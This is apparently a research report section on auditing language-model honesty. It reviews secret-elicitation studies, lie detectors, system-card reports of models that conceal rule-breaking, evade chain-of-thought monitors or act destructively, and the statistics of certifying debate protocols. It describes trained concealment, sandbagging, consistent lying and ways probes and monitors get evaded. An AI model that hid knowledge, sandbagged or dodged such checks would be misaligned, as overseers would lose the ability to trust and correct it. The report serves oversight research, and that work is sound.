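Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. They trained three kinds of model. The first hints at a secret word but never says it. The second obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third tailors its advice to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

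The most effective methods used only text. In one, the auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, where it seems less likely to hide the secret. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

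The internal methods were less effective, but they did help. One was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped computing there. When the gender model refused to answer, for example, words related to women could still appear among these predictions. Another used a sparse autoencoder and gave the auditor the features with the highest values of

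score = average activation × log(1 ÷ share of text on which the feature is active)

The second factor removes features that are active almost everywhere. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 9.2, while one with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all text scores only 3.5.

When users asked the models ordinary questions, the auditor generally guessed better with either method than from the conversation alone. The same information from the models before they learned a secret mostly didn't help, so the signal came from the secret itself. The methods did less well when someone asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, and its activations may then contain little trace of it.

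An auditor of debates could run into the same problem. Bob may not need to represent the fault in the code while he flatly denies it. His activations might be more informative when he has to use what he knows, for instance to steer an argument away from the faulty function.

Every model audited in this study had a secret, and the auditor knew that it had one. The results therefore show how well each method identifies a secret, but not how often it would suggest one in a model that has none.

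### Asking a model about its own lies

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of methods in five settings. In two, an ordinary Claude model lies, either because it has been given a role to play or because the user seems to want to misuse the answer. The other three use models trained to conceal something: the hidden objective described above, an encoded instruction, and mathematical ability that only a password unlocks. The researchers did not let any method learn from labelled lies in these settings, because an auditor would not have such labels in the cases that matter most.

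As well as trying to detect the models' lies, the researchers tried to make them more honest. They fine-tuned each model on examples where the prompt encourages deception but the reply is honest. In one, a car adviser is instructed to play down safety problems and admits this when asked. The average share of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompts also asked for honesty. Steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations, helped somewhat but less than fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the activations generally didn't help, except with the password-locked model.

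The hidden objective was the hardest case. Honesty training got honest answers to 36% of questions about it, compared with 10% for prompting. But an auditor who needs only one confession to follow up can skip the training and ask repeatedly. Prompting the original model for honesty and sampling four answers was about as likely to produce an honest one as sampling a single answer from the best honesty-trained model.

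To detect lies, the researchers quoted a model's conversation back to it as a transcript and asked whether the assistant had said anything false. This simple method had an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a copy of the model trained for honesty instead, reached 0.88. The detectors typically flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged replies contained mistakes.

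Internal methods were mostly disappointing. A steered model classified lies with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A probe set up like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reached 0.96 on role-playing lies by Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.70 on the same material with Claude Haiku 3.5. Using only the last token raised this to 0.82. Adding a follow-up question about lying did not help overall, and the probes did poorly on the model with the hidden objective. Wang and colleagues then stopped working on probes, so these results are evidence against a few designs that received limited effort. A single feature of Claude Haiku 3.5 did separate lies from true answers perfectly in the situation where users hinted at misuse, but it seems to represent the correct option in a multiple-choice question and is of no use for lies about anything else.

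Wang and colleagues also point out that probes and steering have already been useful in audits of leading models, and that honesty may be harder to find in activations than other properties.

Asking worked because most of these models lied in one setting and told the truth in another. A model trained to deny its encoded instruction didn't learn to defend the denial when shown the conversation as somebody else's. The researchers made little effort to build models that lie consistently. Debate training could produce such models, because a debater that contradicts itself gives its opponent an easy argument. Even so, an auditor could easily start by quoting the winning side's arguments to a fresh copy of the debater that isn't competing, and asking whether they contain falsehoods. Internal checks should be judged by whether they find lies that this misses.

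### Whether planted secrets resemble real ones

A planted secret may be easier to find than one that arises in training. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for internal methods on the secret-word model, but they had trained it only on material about the word, which biased its activations towards the word in general. After they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, no method worked well when the auditor asked for the word directly. Similarly, training on one demonstration may reveal less in a model that hides its abilities strategically, rather than because researchers trained it to. Such a model might perform well when it detects signs of training and underperform elsewhere.

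But a planted secret can also be harder to find. Cedar was directly trained to underperform, so it never had to work out a plan in writing that an auditor could read. It may also have learned to underperform by reflex, as other model organisms might. Wang and colleagues found it hard to tell whether their own password-locked model had done so. When they had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user called the model's wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, which suggests that the model knew they were wrong, but also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time.

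The audits are too small to give reliable error rates. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team test ten models, including those in a practice round. The team raised no false alarms in the practice round, where the harmless models had no distracting habits.

An audit closer to debate would plant the secret in a debater. Researchers could train one version of Bob to withhold a certain kind of objection unless given a password, and another to miss such objections by imitating a weaker model. The two would argue alike, but only the first would be withholding objections. Auditors could then compare how well questioning, probes and further training distinguish the two, using debates where the researchers know which version is arguing.

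### What developers report about released models

Released models have no planted secrets, so their developers can't compare the results of an internal check with a known answer. Developers publish their findings in system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards contain the clearest examples of evidence about honesty from a model's internals.

*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations while it broke rules. They regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. The model also occasionally seemed to consider, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. The overall conclusion was that the model had no coherent misaligned goals, but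 that some risk remained.

Anthropic reached a similar finding about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants, and interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is evidence that activations can contain information that a model's text leaves out, even when nobody trained the model to have a secret. But knowing that an action breaks a rule is different from disbelieving a statement. To use such representations to detect lies, auditors would also need to know how often they appear when a model behaves well, for instance when it considers a rule in order to obey it.

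Such findings are one part of a broad assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. For the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

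OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when instructed to. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026), OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious, though Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. This gives internal checks a larger role, because in earlier experiments a monitor that could read the chain of thought was often better than any probe.

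No developer is known to have reported training a released model by debate and then checking the debaters' honesty from their activations. The closest published work is the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, who measured only whether answers were correct. Developers don't publish everything about how they train their models, so one may be using debate without saying so. The FAR.AI team asks developers to disclose more about how they align their models and how well their monitoring works, because outside researchers now have to design tests without knowing what developers have already learned.

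Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's internal checks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did external testing of the 5.1 models for their system card. But Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors of unreleased models generally received only text access. With text access, an auditor can test how a model behaves, but can't check whether a representation the developer labels "concealment" tracks concealment, or how many other labels the developer tried first.

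## How good an internal check must be to certify a protocol

An auditor with full access to a model's activations still has to decide what a detector's alarms show about an oversight protocol. The auditor might want to make any of four claims, listed here from easiest to hardest:

1. This accepted answer deserves review.
2. Protocol A yields fewer dishonest answers than protocol B.
3. At most a share ε of accepted answers is dishonest.
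4. The model is not deliberately withholding what it knows.

In this section, a dishonest answer is an accepted answer that the model defending it disbelieves. The ordering and calculations are original to this report, and the figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

| Claim | Accuracy | Validated labels | Stability across protocols | Resistance to training pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
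| **This answer deserves review** | Better than picking answers at random | Few in advance, if reviewers can settle the cases | Not needed | Enough to catch some of the lies that trained debaters tell |
| **A yields fewer dishonest answers than B** | More alarms on lies than on honest answers | Enough from each protocol to compare error rates | Essential | The same under both protocols |
| **At most a share ε is dishonest** | A known minimum true positive rate, and few false alarms or a reliable way to clear them | Thousands of honest answers, and lies like those that judges accept | Error rates must hold from testing to use | Must hold for debaters trained to win |
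| **The model is not withholding** | Must register knowledge the model never states, on any subject | Many models known to withhold, and many known not to | Must hold in every situation where the model might withhold | Must hold even if the model tries to evade the check |

### From alarms to an estimate

Suppose a detector flags 150 of 10,000 accepted answers, or 1.5%. In earlier tests, it had a true positive rate *t* of 80% and a false positive rate *f* of 1%. If a share *d* of the answers is dishonest, the detector should flag

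share flagged = *d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Solving this for *d* gives

*d* = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

Here, *d* is (0.015 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or about 63 dishonest answers in 10,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is sometimes wrong.

The estimate depends heavily on the true and false positive rates. If the false positive rate in debates is really 1.5%, honest answers alone would produce all 150 alarms, and the estimate drops to zero. If the true positive rate is really 40%, the estimate doubles to about 128.

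Even if both rates are exactly right, chance gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 33 to 93 answers. Measuring the false positive rate on 1,000 debate answers known to be honest would add about ±78 answers of uncertainty, more than the estimate itself. With 10,000 such answers, the added uncertainty falls to about ±25. Nobody has such a collection, because researchers often can't tell whether a model believes what it says.

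The denominator, *t* − *f*, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it shrinks towards zero as a detector gets closer to guessing. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so the denominator is 0.04. If its false positive rate were 1%, the estimate from the same 150 alarms would be 1,250 dishonest answers instead of 63.

### Choosing answers to review

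An auditor who only wants to know which answers to examine can tolerate a lot of this uncertainty. If 63 of the 10,000 answers are dishonest, the detector flags about 150 answers, of which about 50 are dishonest. A random sample of 150 would contain about one. Smith and colleagues also think that a deception detector with any signal at all would have uses.

The auditor doesn't need to know the error rates beforehand, because the reviews show how many alarms were correct, provided reviewers can tell whether each one was. On a question that the judge couldn't check, a review might require weeks of an expert's time, a longer debate, or questions to a fresh copy of the debater. A reviewer who just rereads the winning argument may be fooled by it as the judge was, and record a correct alarm as a false one.

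The reviews also reveal nothing about the 9,850 answers that the detector passed. In this example, 13 of those are dishonest.

### Comparing two protocols

Suppose the detector flags 1.5% of the answers accepted after debate and 2.5% of those accepted after consultancy. If its error rates are the same under both protocols, the difference in dishonesty is

*d*(consultancy) − *d*(debate) = (0.025 − 0.015) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

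Debate yields 127 fewer dishonest answers per 10,000 if the detector's true positive rate is 80%, and 256 fewer if it is 40%. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but debate yields fewer dishonest answers as long as the detector flags lies more often than honest answers. With 10,000 answers from each protocol, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, though with 1,000 from each it easily could.

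The comparison fails if the protocol changes how well the detector works:

| What is true of the detector | Dishonest per 10,000, debate | Dishonest per 10,000, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| It works equally well under both protocols | 63 | 190 |
| It flags 2% of consultants' honest answers instead of 1% | 63 | 64 |
| It catches only 20% of debaters' lies instead of 80% | 263 | 190 |

The case in the second row could occur if consultants write longer or more one-sided answers and the detector responds to that style. The third could occur if opponents expose blatant lies and debaters learn to tell evasive ones instead. Debate would then look better than consultancy even though it produced more dishonest answers.

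The detection rate also depends on which lies the judge accepts. Suppose half of the debaters' lies are blatant and half are subtle, and the detector catches all the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Its true positive rate on all lies is 80%. If the judge rejects every blatant lie, the accepted lies are all subtle, and the relevant true positive rate is 60%.

To check for such effects, researchers could plant known lies in both debates and consultancies, then measure how well the detector catches the lies that the judge accepts in each protocol. They could also insert the same honest statements into both and see whether the detector's scores change.

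### Limiting the share of dishonest answers

Protocol A can be better than protocol B and still be too unreliable to use. A safety case like the one by Buhl and colleagues needs an absolute limit on errors, and how low it must be depends on the stakes. They call a setting low-stakes if ρ × *k* is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the most harm one bad decision can do and *k* is the delay before retraining. If *k* is measured in answers and ε is the fraction of answers that are lies, the average harm from lies between retrainings is at most ε × ρ × *k*. For example, if ε is 0.1%, the model gives 10,000 answers between retrainings, and each lie wastes at most a day of work, the average loss is at most ten days of work.

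The simplest evidence for such a limit is a long series of answers without an alarm. If the detector never flags honest answers, the chance of no alarm in *n* independent answers is (1 − *d* × *t*)ⁿ. Any *d* that makes this chance less than 5% is implausible, which gives a 95% upper limit of

*d* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *t*)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With a true positive rate of 80%, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,750 answers.

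Several things make this harder than the number suggests.

**False alarms.** A detector that flags 1% of honest answers would raise about 37 false alarms in 3,750 answers, so the auditor would practically never see a series with no flags. Reviewers could clear the false alarms, but any lie they cleared by mistake would lower the true positive rate of the whole procedure. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more lies, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Even a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of honest answers would produce about four false alarms in the same series.

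If the detector has caught 80 of 100 test lies, its true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 73%, and the auditor would need about 4,100 answers instead of 3,750. That difference matters far less than whether the test lies resemble those that trained debaters tell. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and a false positive rate of 1% catches only 5% of lies. The upper limit on the lie rate from 3,750 clean answers is then 1.6%, sixteen times higher. If debaters have learned to evade the detector completely, clean answers put no limit on the lie rate.

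A scheming model might lie throughout some runs and not at all in others. If the 3,750 answers come from 75 runs of 50 answers each, they may amount to only 75 independent observations. Even a detector that never missed a deceptive run would then show only that at most 4% of runs are deceptive.

**Changes to the model.** Buhl and colleagues rely on retraining the model while it is in use, which could change the detector's error rates. A reader raised this problem in the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a post by the leader of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Someone, apparently Nanda, predicted in reply that retraining that didn't directly target interpretability tools would break them only if it used a sizeable fraction of the model's total training compute. An auditor could refit the tools when necessary, but would then have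 to measure their error rates again.

Even a sound limit leaves out honest mistakes, which the ε in the safety case includes. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample.

### Ruling out deliberate withholding

A lie detector can't flag Bob for keeping quiet about a fault in Alice's code. To show that he isn't withholding anything, a check would have to detect what he knows but doesn't say, on any subject, and distinguish it from what he doesn't know. Testing many answers isn't enough to show this, because Bob might keep quiet only about the few faults that matter most to him.

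A researcher can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism in a model, but if a search finds nothing, the researcher may have missed a mechanism that is there. Nanda calls this the problem of proving a negative. He asks whether one would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure it has no such mechanism.

One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part and leaving out the rest, which might contain deception. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, don't reproduce a model's activations completely, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studies the part they leave unexplained.

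The alternative is a track record. Researchers could build many models that withhold something and count how often a method identifies them. If it identifies all of *n* such models, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is

0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten successes out of ten show only that the method detects at least 74% of such models. Showing that it detects at least 95% requires 59 successes without a failure, and showing 99.9% requires about 3,000. The test would also need harmless models, since a method that flags every model would otherwise pass. The only blue team in the audit by Taylor and colleagues examined ten models in total and misjudged several. Even 3,000 successes would be evidence only about secrets that researchers had planted.

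An auditor could more realistically claim something narrower, such as that Bob doesn't withhold memory errors he has found in programs of a certain kind. Researchers could deliberately induce that kind of withholding and test their method on many examples of it.

### When two imperfect checks are better than one

An auditor may have no single check that is good enough, but debate and a probe could make up for each other's misses. The result depends on whether they miss the same lies:

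joint miss rate = share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 10% of lies and their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of the lies the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If both miss the same lies, together they still miss 10%.

Two checks can have related errors even if neither influences the other. Suppose 80% of lies are easy and each check misses 2.5% of them, while 20% are hard and each check misses 40% of those. Each check again misses 10% of lies overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both checks miss easy lies that make up 0.05% of all lies and hard lies that make up 3.2%. The total of about 3.3% is more than three times the 1% that both would miss if their errors were independent across all lies.

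In a debate, the first check is the judge, helped by the opponent, and the second is a probe on the debater's activations. They could miss the same lies for several reasons:

- **The probe may track the judge's opinion.** If it has learned what a person would believe, as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator does, it passes exactly the lies that persuaded the judge.
- **They may depend on the same people.** If the probe's training labels come from people with the same misconceptions as the judge, these misconceptions affect both.
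- **The same wording may fool both.** A vague, carefully hedged answer gives the opponent little to attack, and Cundy and Gleave's models evaded their probe with answers of this sort.
- **Training may connect them.** Holding the probe out of training removes this connection but not the others.

There are also reasons to expect a probe and a judge to make different errors. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model that FAR.AI built to mislead a weak monitor. Given a programming problem and one test case, the model writes a program that works only for that case, then gives a dubious argument that this is acceptable. The monitor, a small Llama model, accepts the program even after being warned about this trick. A judge could fall for the same argument, but a probe doesn't evaluate arguments. The opponent, unlike a probe, needs no labelled lies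 and can point to a specific fault for the judge to check.

To find out how independent the probe is of the judge, researchers should test the probe on lies the judge has accepted, not on lies in general. If the probe catches 80% of all lies but only 30% of accepted ones, an auditor should use the 30% figure. No published experiment is known to have measured a probe's catch rate on accepted lies.

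Adding more tools of the same kind may not help much. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so the two would tend to fail together if an auditor used both.

### Combining arguments in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole arguments, and hope that several independent but flawed ones could together make a decent safety case. They would combine arguments from debate and from a model's internals with evidence about how the system behaves, for instance in honeypots (tests designed to elicit misbehavior).

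How much an internal check helps depends on the structure of the arguments. The debate argument requires four claims to be true. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the argument has a 66% chance of holding. With an independent argument from the model's internals that is equally likely to hold, the chance that both fail is 12%, down from 34% for the debate argument alone.

But the two arguments may not be independent. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new techniques based on a model's internals to show that debaters have explored enough in training. If the same technique supports both arguments, a flaw in it undermines both. Suppose the technique has a 90% chance of working and the rest of each argument has a 73% chance of holding. Each argument still has a 66% chance of holding, but the probability that both fail rises from 12% to 17%.

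A developer could reduce this dependence by using a different tool for each argument, such as heuristic explanations of training for the debate argument and a held-out probe for the argument from internals. The developer would still have to show that the tools don't fail for the same reasons.

### How reliable interpretability can become

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that interpretability could eventually provide an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in a model, including a tendency to deceive. He considered behaviour alone a poor guide to deceit. He wrote that asking a model about its intentions is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

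Recent progress encouraged Amodei. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so they had probably found only a few per cent. They had also begun to trace circuits, groups of features that carry out steps of reasoning. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for "Texas" activates, then one for "Austin". In an auditing game, several teams had found a planted problem, some of them using interpretability.

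He would bet strongly that interpretability would be able to reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His main worry was that extremely capable AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In his post, written partly in response to Amodei, he argued that neither interpretability nor any other current line of research would produce them for superintelligent systems. According to a published abstract of the post, his main reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to compare their results with, and that it is hard to show that a model contains no deception. One source of error is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts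 than it has neurons by letting them overlap. He also doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

He thinks people often hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Both have serious flaws, and behavioural tests can be made stronger. Testers could ask the same questions of many copies of a model that can't coordinate, or edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested.

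One reader objected that behavioural methods may look better in research than they would in practice, because companies work much harder to make a released model sound friendly and honest than researchers do with a model organism. A released model's text could therefore reveal less than its activations, even where the opposite is true in experiments.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, partly because they have different standards. Amodei wants to detect *most* problems, while Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that detected most problems would easily be good enough to choose answers for review. An auditor could also use it to compare protocols if its error rates were stable, and to put an upper bound on the share of dishonest answers if they knew what percentage of problems it detected. The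 tool couldn't rule out deliberate withholding, because the problems it missed might be the ones a model was hiding.

Another reader argued that interpretability only needs to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one generation of models to the next. This comparison wouldn't require exact error rates, but the rates would have to stay the same across generations, and Nanda is sceptical of that too. When someone mentioned that Apollo Research's probes had caught 95–99% of deception, he answered that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. He thought that level of confidence might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied area with reasonably reliable labels.

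In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda nevertheless called himself a convert to probes, a "really boring" technique that works. An excerpt from *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as doubting that interpretability, or anything else, could guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team had stopped trying to understand models completely. It now works on problems where it can test whether a method helps, and often tries simple methods first. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly reports that lie detectors built from maps of a model's features generally did no better than simpler methods, though it says the field has new momentum.

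By September 2026, Amodei was more worried about time, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems' ability to build their successors could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes him as writing that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside Anthropic's models. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which could let them measure a detector's error rates themselves.

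In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require interpretability tests, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he lists testing and auditing among five things AI legislation should include.

A law or standard that relied on an internal check would have to specify which claim the check must support, because a detector good enough to select answers for review may be useless for limiting ε. The FAR.AI team asks developers whether speed, accuracy or a low false positive rate matters most when they use lie detectors in training. To certify a protocol, an auditor would also need to know the detector's true positive rate on accepted lies and have evidence that this rate holds for the debaters in question.
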